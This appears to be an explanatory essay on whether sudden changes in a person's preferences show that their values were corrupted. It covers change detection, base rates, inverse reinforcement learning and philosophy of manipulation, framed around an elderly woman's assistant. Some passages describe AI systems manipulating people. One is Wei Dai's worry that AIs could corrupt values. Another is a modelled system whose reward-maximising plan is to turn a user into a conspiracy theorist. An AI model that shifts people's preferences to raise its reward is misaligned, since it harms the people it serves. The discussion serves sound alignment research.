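# Sudden preference shifts as evidence that a person's values have been corrupted

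## The question, and how a warning sign is scored

An AI system that works for one person for a long time can learn what they want by watching their choices. This method is harder to apply when the choices change. Suppose an assistant has handled the money, letters and calendar of a 71-year-old woman, Ruth, for three years. She has given a little each month to a hospice, helped a grandson with his rent and kept Thursdays free for two old friends. Then, within a week, she stops the donations and the help with rent, tells the assistant to put the friends off indefinitely, and asks it to send most of her savings to a group she has never mentioned. She gives each instruction herself, in plain words, and confirms it when the assistant asks. The assistant has to decide whether to follow her new choices or keep to the old ones.

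At least two explanations fit the record. Perhaps Ruth has just learnt that she has the disease that killed her sister, the group pays for research into it, her grandson has found a job, and she can't face company for now. Or perhaps a man who telephones every evening has persuaded her that her grandson is robbing her and that her friends know about it. The log of choices would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't record what led her to make them.

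So far the assistant has learnt Ruth's *revealed preferences*, which are what an observer infers a person wants from their choices rather than their words. Ruth is the assistant's *principal*, the person whose wishes it is there to serve. If the caller is behind the change, she has undergone *value corruption*, a change in what someone wants that comes from a process which gives the new wants no authority. One such process is *manipulation*, influence that changes a person's wants or choices by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, as the caller does when he plays on Ruth's fear of theft. *Capture* is a lasting state in which a person's choices serve another party who controls what they see, fear or depend on. Ruth would be captured if, a year later, the caller were the only person she still spoke to. A change is *legitimate* if there was no defect in how it came about, whatever its content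 or speed. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a defect.

Ruth's record also has a *change point*, the moment when the process generating a series of choices switches from one pattern to another. Statisticians have procedures for finding such moments. A *shift detector* raises an alarm when recent choices no longer fit the earlier pattern, its *baseline*. The assistant could run a detector on Ruth's choices and treat an alarm as a sign that somebody has corrupted her values. Most of the evidence about how much to trust that sign comes from outside computer science.

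### Where the problem comes from

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, raised the problem in two short posts in December 2018, both listed on the topic page *Human-AI Safety*. Dai began from a known weakness of machine learning. A trained system behaves sensibly on inputs like those it was trained on, but it can go badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs (distributional shift) or on inputs that someone has deliberately found to make it fail (adversarial examples). Human values also formed in a fairly narrow range of situations, and Dai saw no reason to think they were exempt from the same problems.

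On this argument, an AI can corrupt people while sincerely trying to help them. It might give them power faster than they can mature morally, or offer pleasures that some part of their motivation cannot resist. It might respond to a request for ethical advice with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Even an honest effort to find out what someone would like best could turn into a search for inputs that make their values misfire.

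Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation, in which people use their own AIs to change what others value. Attack looks easier than defence here, because the attacker can check whether the target has started to do things that benefit the attacker, while the defender has no comparable test for telling manipulation apart from useful information. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent this manipulation but also stop the person from learning anything. In November 2025 Dai still included both kinds of manipulation in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of risks that may need spelling out for researchers, company leaders and governments.

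Some of Dai's readers thought the comparison with machine learning too strong, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a gut reaction is leading them somewhere strange. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning check each other, but pointed out that they can also fail in the same direction. A more basic objection is that a person's values have nothing to be wrong about, so if Ruth now wants to fund the group, that is what she wants. Dai replied that some values seem more arbitrary than others, and that one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain has a weaker claim than one learnt in childhood or backed by good reasons. This is more an intuition than an argument, though most people probably share it, and the notion of value corruption depends on it.

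If corruption does happen, a system that learns values from behaviour will learn the corrupted ones, because what people do after manipulation is also behaviour. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the most ambitious form of such a system as one that infers an explicit utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) from what people do and then maximises it. If a man at gunpoint said he was happy, a learner that assumes every utterance is sincere would infer that he enjoys having guns pointed at him. Ordinary training methods already face subtler versions of this problem. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) deals with choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's answer for the opposite one and the person defends it without noticing the swap. The paper cites earlier experiments in which the swapped preferences carried over into people's later choices, and argues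 that training on human feedback cannot distinguish such made-up justifications from genuine ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this difficulty mathematically. Its opening example is similar to Ruth's. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget all that and order fast food. The usual model of an AI system scores every outcome with one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the reward function varies with the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

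Another of their characters, Bob, rates being shown conspiracy material at −100 in his natural state. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next showing at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 the first time and gains 100 every time after that, so over any run longer than two steps its best plan is to convert him. A system that sticks to Bob's starting preferences would leave him alone, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one for good.

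Carroll and colleagues then took the step that matters most for Ruth. They kept the mathematics of Bob's case but told other stories around it, and in some of those stories the influence seemed desirable. They concluded that the mathematics alone may not always determine which preferences should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about an AI choosing whether to follow a person's latest moral preferences, earlier ones, or a mixture. The right choice depends on the mechanism that produced the change.

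Speed is appealing as a warning sign largely because an assistant sees when a person's preferences changed but rarely sees how. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) include speed in a proposed rule for AI systems. They compare a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with what those preferences would be under a reference policy, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap at time *t* is Δ(*t*). The rule caps both the sum of the gaps over the whole period and each individual gap, Δ(*t*) ≤ δ. Kanwal and Tran describe the second cap as a limit on the speed of change. They regard preference change as natural, but are concerned about large or rapid shifts that the system mainly drives, especially when the person ends up worse off.

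As written, though, the cap on each gap limits only how far the person is from the reference at any moment. To limit how fast they move, the rule would have to compare Δ(*t*) with Δ(*t* − 1). The rule also concerns an AI's own influence, which its designers can at least try to model. Ruth's assistant has to deal with somebody else's influence, and has only her past choices to compare with the new ones.

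### Two ways to be wrong

A change in preferences can be sudden or gradual, and either kind can be corrupt or legitimate. If the caller turned Ruth against her family in a week, her change was sudden and corrupt, and an alarm would be right. Suppose instead that a man who has bought meat every day for thirty years visits a slaughterhouse and never buys it again. His change is just as sudden, but nobody appears to have tampered with him, so an alarm would be a *false alarm*.

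Gradual change divides in the same way. A trainee banker who teaches evening classes may come, over ten years, to care less about money and more about teaching. A detector tuned to abrupt shifts correctly gives no warning. Another woman's husband may discourage her a little at a time, first from seeing one friend, then from working late, then from keeping her own bank account, until after four years she wants nothing that he does not want. No week looks much different from the week before, so the detector gives no warning here either, and this counts as a *miss*.

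After a false alarm, the assistant second-guesses someone who has every right to change their mind, perhaps when the change matters most to them. If it misses a real case, it works with full competence for whoever is exploiting its principal, while believing it is being loyal. Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the number of each matters.

### An invented example

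The numbers in this example are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose that of 10,000 people with AI assistants, 100 have corrupted values. That 1% share is the *base rate*, which is how common corruption is before anyone has looked at any sign. A shift detector flags 60% of the corrupted people and 5% of the others, so it raises 60 true alarms and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900). Only 60 of the 555 alarms, about 11%, are right, because uncorrupted people far outnumber corrupted ones. The detector also misses 40 corrupted people.

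The usual measure of a sign's strength is its *likelihood ratio*. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* explains it for medical tests as how many times more likely a result is in people with a disease than in people without it. Here the ratio is 60% divided by 5%, or 12. Multiplying the odds of corruption before the alarm, 1 to 99, by 12 gives odds of 12 to 99 after it, which is the same 11%. A ratio of 12 is respectable, and the alarm has made corruption about eleven times as probable as it was, but it is still by far the less likely explanation.

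Silence carries some information too. Among the 9,445 people whom the detector did not flag, 40 have corrupted values, about 0.4% instead of 1%.

Suppose the manipulators learn that abrupt changes attract attention, so they work slowly. The detector now flags only 5% of their victims, the same share as among everyone else. It raises 5 true alarms and the same 495 false ones, so 1% of alarms are correct, which is the base rate. The likelihood ratio has fallen to 1, and an alarm no longer helps the assistant judge whether someone has been manipulated, even though the detector still finds real shifts in people's choices. If the manipulators became even more careful, and the detector flagged only 2% of their victims, a sudden change would be slight evidence that a person had not been manipulated.

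Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Invented case (10,000 people) | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Corrupted people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 corrupted; flags 60% of them, 5% of the rest | 60 | 495 | 11% | 40 |
| Slow manipulation: flags 5% of the corrupted | 5 | 495 | 1% | 95 |
| Flags every corrupted person | 100 | 495 | 17% | 0 |
| Flags only 0.5% of the rest | 60 | about 50 | 55% | 40 |
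| 1,000 corrupted instead of 100 | 600 | 450 | 57% | 400 |

Catching every victim barely raises the share of alarms that are correct, but cutting false alarms to a tenth makes most alarms correct. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this point about software that watches computer networks for intruders. Because intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate is what limits such a system.

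Some real medical tests have much the same profile. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives an example in which 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 90% of the cancers, and 9% of healthy women also test positive. Only about 9% of the positive results come from women who have cancer. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, cited in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, found that 76% of participants, including medical professionals, failed to calculate correctly how often a positive test is right. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that counting people instead of multiplying percentages helps, which is why the example above uses whole numbers of people.

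An assistant should not ignore an alarm just because it is right only 11% of the time, but the sensible response depends on how much harm that response could do. A one-in-nine chance that a stranger is emptying Ruth's savings seems reason enough to hold the transfer for a few days and ask her some questions. It is a poor reason to overrule her, since eight times out of nine she would merely have changed her mind. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive but acting on none makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times.

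The calculation depends on three numbers, which were invented for the example. For real people, they are matters of fact: how often corruption appears as an abrupt change, how often innocent change is just as abrupt, and how common corruption is overall. The evidence below, from surveys, the history of conversion, fraud controls, experiments, and records of AI use, bears on at least one of them.

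## Statistical theory: what a change detector can and cannot report

At most, a shift detector can show that a person's recent choices do not fit the preferences behind the earlier ones, and when the change happened. Ruth's assistant needs to know more than that. Still, a detector's method affects which changes it catches and which it misses, and some of the results are surprising.

### Choices that fit one set of preferences

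Showing that preferences have changed requires a test of whether they could have stayed the same. Economists have had one since 1967, when Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about consumer choice. The test uses the prices a shopper faced and the quantities she bought on each of several occasions. It assumes that she prefers more to less, but doesn't assume any particular formula for her tastes.

Suppose tea costs £1 a packet and cake £2 a slice one week, and a woman buys 2 packets of tea and 4 slices of cake for £10. The next week the two prices are swapped, and she buys 4 packets and 2 slices, again for £10. Each week she turned down the other week's basket, which would have cost only £8. No fixed ranking of baskets in which more is better is consistent with both choices.

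In a longer record the contradiction may run in a loop, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Afriat proved that if the record contains no such loop, then some single utility function fits every choice in it. To look for one, a computer tries to give each basket *x*ₜ a score *u*ₜ, and each occasion a positive number λₜ for what an extra pound was worth at the time, so that for every pair of occasions *s* and *t*

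*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ stands for the prices. In words, another basket may score higher than the one she chose, but only by as much as the extra money it would have cost that day was worth to her. A basket that would have cost less must score lower. If some set of numbers satisfies all the inequalities at once, one stable utility function fits the record, and otherwise none does.

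Engineers usually start by assuming what a chooser is trying to maximise. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2018), in *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing*, recommend Afriat's test because it starts from the data and does not assume that the chooser is maximising anything. They illustrate it with an auction among Princeton students, Twitter hashtags, and the electricity consumption of the province of Ontario, so the chooser need not be a person.

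Passing the test may be only weak evidence that preferences are stable. If prices never change, a shopper will pass however her tastes change, because a basket that cost more than another last week still costs more this week. *It's complicated* (2026) applied a test of this kind to household surveys to check whether people have the same preferences when single and in a couple. It clearly rejected stable preferences in one panel, but not for some combinations of years in two others. Some of those combinations were consecutive years in which prices had moved too little to give the test much power. Ruth's assistant would often have the same problem. A Thursday with old friends has no price that goes up and down, so her choices could pass the test for years while her preferences changed.

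### Putting a date on the change

A failed test shows that no single utility function fits, but not when the trouble began. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, extended Afriat's theorem to find the date. They suppose that a person maximises some unknown utility *v*(*x*) up to an unknown time τ, and from then on maximises

*u*(*x*) = *v*(*x*) + α′*x*.

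The added term α′*x* is a bonus for every unit of each good, and α lists the size of the bonus for each good. Their method tests each possible date by applying Afriat's inequalities to the choices before it and a modified version, which allows for the bonus, to the choices after it. If the inequalities have a solution, the record fits a single jump on that date. In noisy data no date fits perfectly, so the method calculates the smallest correction that would make each date fit and picks the date that needs the smallest correction.

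Aprem and Krishnamurthy tested this on 1,000 simulated records of an agent that chose between two goods and whose utility function changed suddenly at the 26th observation. They compared their method with CUSUM, a standard procedure for finding shifts. CUSUM had a large advantage because they gave it the exact utility functions from before and after the change, so it only had to find the date. Their own method had neither function and did about as well. That is a good result, but the simulated agent changed only once, and in exactly the form the method assumes. Ruth might change more than once or in a different way.

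Aprem and Krishnamurthy also tried real data from the Buzz Game, a fantasy stock market run by Yahoo and the publisher O'Reilly Media in 2005. Players traded shares in rival technologies and could see how many people were searching for each one. Aprem and Krishnamurthy used the April data for the wireless market, where Wi-Fi competed with another standard, WiMAX. They treated the search counts as prices and the average share prices as quantities bought. The data for the whole month failed Afriat's test, but the data up to 17 April passed. The extended model fitted the rest with a change on 18 April, just after Intel announced a WiMAX chip. The smallest bonus that would explain the change was 5.9 for WiMAX and zero for Wi-Fi.

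The detector had picked up the players' response to news. As far as anyone knows, nobody had manipulated them. Aprem and Krishnamurthy say that marketing, advertising and changes in "ground truth" can all shift a utility function, and the same term, α′*x*, represents all of them. An advertising campaign with no facts in it could also have produced the 5.9.

One headline that fits one date is weak evidence that the method finds such events reliably. The market data also averaged the choices of many traders rather than tracking one person's. An average can move because different people traded that day, even if no individual's preferences changed.

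If this had been Ruth's record, the alarm on 18 April would have been false, like an alarm over the man who gave up meat, even though the statistics behind it were right. Better detection removes only the alarms caused by noise, and it may well raise more alarms over people who have really changed their minds.

### Cumulative sums and the choice of baseline

CUSUM, the rival method in that simulation, is short for "cumulative sum". E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published it in 1954, and factories still use it to notice when a machine has gone out of adjustment. It is also a reasonable model of how an assistant might watch a single number, such as how much Ruth gives away each week. The procedure adds up small surprises until together they are too big to ignore. In the form that the documentation of the statistics program JMP gives, the running total after week *t* is

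*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*).

Here *z*ₜ is how far the week's figure lies above the baseline, in units of its ordinary variation. The allowance *k* is subtracted every week to keep small deviations from piling up, and the total never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*. A second total of the same kind can detect moves in the other direction.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal, as an example without noise shows. Suppose that *k* is 0.5, *h* is 5, and Ruth's figure jumps by 2 units and stays there. A fixed baseline remains at her old level. A moving baseline, the average of the previous eight weeks, gradually moves toward her new level, so the deviation shrinks by 0.25 a week.

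| Week after the jump | Deviation, fixed baseline | Running total | Deviation, moving baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.0 (alarm) | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 9.0 | 0.75 | 5.25 (alarm) |

Both detectors catch the jump, but the moving-baseline detector does so two weeks later and only barely. Its total falls back to the threshold by week 8, which ends the alarm, and reaches zero by week 18. If the jump had been 1.9 units instead of 2, that total would have peaked at about 4.8, too low to raise an alarm, while the fixed-baseline detector would still have raised one in week 4.

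If the figure instead drifts upwards by 0.05 units a week, there is never an alarm. The previous eight weeks are on average 4.5 weeks in the past, so the figure exceeds the moving baseline by 4.5 × 0.05 = 0.225 every week. That is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the total stays at zero. Yet after 100 weeks Ruth has moved 5 units, two and a half times the jump that set off both detectors. Someone who knew the settings could push her at a steady rate of up to about 0.11 units a week, or 11 units in 100 weeks, without detection.

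The same slow drift does raise an alarm when it is measured against the fixed baseline. The deviation passes 0.5 after week 10, and the accumulated excess reaches 5.25 in week 24, when Ruth has moved only 1.2 units. Statistical methods can therefore detect gradual manipulation, but detectors that keep updating their baseline miss it. Maghsoodloo's lecture notes, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (2013), describe detecting gradual shifts as CUSUM's main use and add that it can do better on sudden shifts than older control charts.

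A fixed baseline is the obvious choice for a machine, because the manufacturer knows how wide a bolt should be. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, a guide to a spreadsheet add-in, tells users to enter a target, typically the midpoint of the product's specification or its historical average. Ruth has no specification, and no particular year of her history is the correct one to use as a baseline.

A fixed baseline can produce false alarms when a person changes slowly, as with the trainee banker who comes to prefer teaching. If his figure drifts at 0.05 units a week, an assistant with a fixed baseline raises its alarm in week 24 and never switches it off. If it takes a fresh baseline after each alarm, it raises one every 24 weeks, or 21 in ten years. All of them are false, because the change is part of his growing up. A moving baseline would have raised no alarm, for the same reason that it misses a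 manipulator who works slowly.

In principle, the baseline could be the path Ruth would have taken without the influence, like the reference policy in Kanwal and Tran's rule. But nobody knows that path for a caller the assistant has never heard before.

Real records also contain noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured how people's answers to the same question differ from one occasion to the next. This noise makes the threshold a compromise as well. SigmaXL notes that setting *h* at 4 instead of 5 catches a small shift sooner but causes more false alarms.

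### Slow values, sudden choices

The figures above are based on the assumption that choices change in step with the values behind them, but many choices do not. Suppose a man spends every Friday evening at a chess club and could go to a choir instead. He values the club at 10 and the choir at 9, and each week the club's value to him falls by 0.01 and the choir's rises by 0.01. The two are level in week 50, and from week 51 on he always goes to the choir. His calendar would show a sudden switch, although his valuation of each activity had changed gradually, by about half a point in a year.

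The reason is that a choice depends on which option comes out on top and not on how far ahead it is. The models that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey make this precise. In these models the probability of choosing option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(*Q*(*a*)/σ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*b*)/σ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the value of the option, the sum runs over all the options *b*, and σ is the size of the passing influences that the person feels and the observer cannot see, such as a headache or the offer of a lift. As σ shrinks towards zero, the person always takes the option with the largest value. The table gives the chance that the man goes to the choir, for three sizes of σ and exactly the same slow drift.

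| Week | Club's lead over choir | No passing influences | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| 50 | 0 | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | −0.2 | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| 100 | −1.0 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The man wavers for two years when σ is 0.5, but goes from almost never to almost always in twenty weeks when σ is 0.05. His values move at the same speed in both cases, so how abrupt the change looks depends on how consistent he is. This is a problem for the proposed warning sign, because steady people, whose habits give an assistant the clearest baseline, are also the ones whose slow changes of mind look like jumps. Ruth, with her three years of free Thursdays, is probably one of them.

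A sudden change in values can also leave behavior unchanged. If some shock had cut the club's value from 10 to 9.1 in a single night, the man would still have been there the following Friday, because 9.1 is more than 9. His calendar would not have shown this drop of nearly a whole point, even though it changed completely after a slow shift of half a point on each side.

So a manipulator who works slowly may still set off a detector. The husband who wears down his wife's independence over four years may cause a sudden, visible change when she closes her bank account. A decade of honest reflection may also lead to one, when a banker resigns. Watching amounts instead of yes-or-no decisions would partly solve this problem. If the chess player had been dividing his savings between the two societies, his drift might have shown up month by month. But many of the most important choices, such as resigning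 or selling a house, can't be made by degrees.

### Values, beliefs and circumstances

A sudden change in a person's choices need not come from a change in her values. In Rawat and Rust's models, the value *Q* of an option depends on what the person gets from it now, what she expects to follow from it, and how much weight she gives to the future. Her choices depend only on the differences between the options' *Q*s, so when one of those differences changes, an observer cannot tell from her choices which of these factors caused it.

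Suppose Ruth rates a treatment for her sister's disease at 100 and keeping her savings at 20. She thinks there is a 5% chance that her money would bring the treatment about, so the transfer is worth 5 to her and she keeps the savings. After a telephone call, she puts the chance at 40%. The transfer is now worth 40, and she tells the assistant to make it. Her values have not changed. But an observer who assumed she still believed in the 5% could explain her instruction by supposing that the treatment had become worth 800 to her. Both accounts predict the same instruction, and neither shows whether the caller was a research doctor or a fraud.

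The weight she gives the future could also have changed. A woman who has just learnt that she is seriously ill may stop saving and give up long projects without caring any less for anyone. Or her circumstances could have changed. Her friends may have moved away, making the Thursdays impossible. Afriat's test addresses one rival explanation of this sort by accounting for prices and budgets, but only those in the record.

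By Rawat and Rust's count of parameters, if a person faces ten kinds of situation with three options in each, her choices reveal only 20 independent numbers, however long an observer watches. But it takes 321 numbers to describe her rewards, her beliefs about what leads to what, and how much weight she gives the future.

Economists get around this problem by assuming part of the answer. Anderson and colleagues (2025), whom Rawat and Rust cite, inferred what professional tennis players believe about their own serves by assuming, reasonably, that a server wants to win the game. An assistant could assume that Ruth's values are constant and treat every surprise as a change of belief, or assume the reverse. Either way, its conclusion about what changed would come from the assumption.

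Experiments can reveal some things about an agent's rewards that observation alone cannot. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that an agent's rewards can be recovered, up to a constant, from its behaviour in two environments that work differently enough. But the proof requires the rewards to be the same in both environments, and a change detector's alarm puts that assumption in doubt.

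*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) addresses the separate problem of identifying beliefs. A person's ordinary choices reveal how likely she thinks an event is only if we assume she values the stakes equally whether or not it happens. Ruth can hardly value money the same whether or not her grandson is a thief. Tsakas proposes using a proxy, a second uncertain matter in which she has no stake of her own once the first is settled. We can then infer her beliefs about her grandson from her beliefs about the proxy. This might work, but the assistant would have to offer her new choices, which is closer to interviewing her than to reading a log.

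### Preferences that change while someone is inferring them

Most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour avoid the problem by assuming that nothing changes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to allow for people's imperfections and finds that nearly all of them treat the person's way of behaving as fixed. It instead studies someone who is still learning how to get what they want. Such a person's behaviour changes even though their goal does not, so learning is another innocent explanation for an apparent shift in preferences.

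The same ambiguity is worse when the goal can change. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an observer has only one unknown function to identify when the reward function is fixed, but when it changes, the ambiguity can arise again at every step. Infinitely many sequences of rewards would explain any given sequence of behaviour. They therefore assume that rewards stay constant between rare switches, and look for the explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period of constant reward as far as possible before allowing a switch. They proved that no explanation has fewer switches than the one it finds, and it recovered the changing rewards accurately in small simulated worlds.

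This detector is useful, but running it on Ruth's record could not show that her values had changed abruptly, because it can only report changes as switches. If her values had drifted, it would report the drift as one or more steps. Shehab and colleagues mention other methods that assume rewards change gradually, and those would tend to smooth a real jump into a slope. In each case, someone decided whether changes are typically sudden or gradual before the data came in.

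*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents an algorithm that needs no model of how the reward jumps. It adjusts its estimate by a step of constant size after every observation, instead of by ever smaller steps, so the estimate never settles and can follow a reward that jumps at unknown moments. The paper uses a model of the jumps only to analyse how well the tracking works. Following the jumps is not enough for Ruth, though, because an estimate that keeps up with her latest choices will also take on corrupted ones.

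### New values or mistakes

All these methods assume that people's choices serve their own preferences fairly well, apart from some noise. But Ruth may be frightened or confused, and what she does may not serve anything she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if we don't know how rational someone is, we can't infer their preferences from behaviour alone, even if we favour simpler explanations.

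Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function *R*, which is what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. The planner produces her behaviour π from the reward, so *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees only π. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because one can always define a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward.

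Three explanations therefore fit any record of behaviour that Ruth could leave. She might be perfectly rational and want exactly what she does. She might be perfectly perverse, hating everything she does and always choosing the worst option. Or she might want nothing and simply behave that way. More data cannot help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows her behaviour completely. An AI that tries to serve her cannot avoid the problem by being cautious. Whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

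The usual remedy when too many explanations fit is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that this makes matters worse, because the three absurd accounts are among the simplest. Any sensible account of a person also has a mirror image, with wants and planner both reversed, that is almost exactly as simple. Sensible accounts are probably long, because they have to spell out how human judgement goes wrong. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people has to include this effect and how it differs between goods. This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture.

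In practice, people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, and nobody believes that a grandmother hates everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what is reasonable to want and how it is reasonable to pursue it. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than matters of taste. Gorman and Armstrong doubt that anyone could write out the full list by hand.

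The theorem therefore still allows the assistant to draw conclusions about a person's values, provided that somebody supplies the assumptions, and those can be wrong. Most people's way of deciding probably stays roughly the same in most months, so it is tempting to assume that when a person's choices change, her wants must have changed. But a manipulator often changes how someone decides, by hurrying her, frightening her or keeping her from sleeping. If this happened to Ruth, an assistant that made this assumption would record the resulting choices as her new values.

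Armstrong and Mindermann define manipulation by an AI as pushing a person towards situations in which her behaviour serves her own reward function very badly. This appealing definition could also apply to a man on the telephone. But to use it, the assistant would already have to know what Ruth wants and how she errs in pursuing it.

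## Philosophical argument: whether the speed of a change bears on its legitimacy

Philosophers who write about corrupted values often imagine the corruption happening overnight. Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* retells one of the best known of Alfred Mele's many stories of this kind. Ann and Beth are colleagues in a philosophy department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but she cares about many things more than philosophy and has thought for years about why. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking of values and erase whatever competes with it. Soon afterwards Beth stays late to review a manuscript because she wants to.

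Most people feel that something is wrong with Beth's new devotion to work but not with Ann's, even though the two women now want the same things. Like Ruth's assistant, an assistant that had served Beth for years would see a settled pattern abruptly replaced by a different one. A shift detector measures the right thing if the speed of Beth's change makes it illegitimate, but if something else does, speed is at best a clue to the problem.

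### What the brainwashers bypassed

Mele's own diagnosis concerns how the person acquired the values. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) sets out Mele's 1995 account of autonomy, or self-government. Roughly, Mele thinks a person does not hold a value autonomously if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and nothing she could bring herself to do would now get rid of it. Those capacities include assessing and revising her principles, and deciding on informed reflection which ones to stand by.

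Speed does appear in a later condition, which Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends. A man is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent, "suddenly and radically transformed" them, so that the action now attracts him.
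4. As a result, either he cannot bring himself to do anything else, or he can do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave him.

Mele's conditions include the word "suddenly", but he does not offer them as a complete account of what goes wrong. *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) explains that the conditions describe such a stark change because Mele wrote them to capture stark cases. Suppose the dean had hired a slower team, who altered Beth's values a little each night for two years. She would end up with the same values, by the same means, and know just as little about what was done to her. The third condition would no longer fit her, but it is hard to believe that the dean would have wronged her less by changing her values gradually.

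A sudden change can also happen without anyone implanting new values. In a 2009 paper, Mele imagined giving Chuck, a man who enjoys killing, a vivid vision of the Good, Plato's perfect standard of goodness. The vision lasts a single day, which Chuck spends doing good deeds. Mele would not say whether Chuck deserves credit without knowing how the vision works, but he insisted that showing someone the Good is very different from erasing their values and putting in new ones.

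Bypassing a person's judgement is not enough to make a change illegitimate, because it happens all the time. De Marco points out that a spike in blood sugar or a bout of indigestion can affect a decision this way. Mele describes a mild case of manipulation in which Carl has given up snacks but feels a couple of urges a day and gives in about one day in ten. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that produces one more urge of the usual strength, and Carl eats. Mele thinks Carl is probably still responsible. Theorists of bypassing therefore add that the change must be substantial. De Marco's list of what might make it substantial includes how many attitudes changed, how far each one moved, how central they are to the person and how easily she can resist them, but it does not include speed.

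A better argument for caring about speed starts from a view held by the philosophers Michael McKenna and John Martin Fischer, whom De Marco discusses. They think part of what goes wrong is that the victim had no real opportunity to examine the new value before acting on it. Examining a value takes time, which a slow change seems to allow. If the brainwashers needed two years, Beth would find only a slight new taste for overtime on the first morning. She would judge it with values that were still almost entirely her own, and she might well reject it.

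How much this protects her depends on what she notices and on which values she uses to judge it. In another of Mele's stories, scientists give a selfish father the values of a devoted one while he sleeps. He wakes surprised at how much he cares about his daughter, thinks it over carefully, embraces his new outlook and borrows a large sum for her college fees. He had time to reflect, but he reflected with the implanted values. De Marco reports that no defender of bypassing has a full account of how such a person becomes free again. Over two years, Beth would develop the same problem gradually, since each month she would be judging with fewer of her original values.

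De Marco contrasts the father with Judith, in whom manipulators implant only a strong desire to punch a friend. The rest of her is intact, so an hour's thought might be enough for her to disown the desire. Time helps people like Judith, who can see what has changed and still have their old values to judge it by.

### Frankfurt's reply

Harry Frankfurt held that a person is responsible for acting on a desire if she stands behind it wholeheartedly and it fits well enough with the rest of her mind, no matter how she came by it. On this view, Beth is as responsible as Ann. Manuel Vargas, whom Cyr quotes, accepts this even for a version of the case in which Beth has evil values for one day and is her old self the next.

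If Frankfurt is right, speed cannot matter in itself, but it may matter indirectly, because a sudden desire may not fit with the person's other desires and values. Judith's urge to punch her friend fails Frankfurt's test because it clashes with the rest of her character. Beth's new values pass because her brainwashers replaced her whole ranking of values, leaving nothing for the new ones to clash with. The test therefore counts values as more the victim's own when the manipulation is more thorough. An assistant that followed it might stop a clumsy swindler but would obey one skilled enough to make the victim's values consistent.

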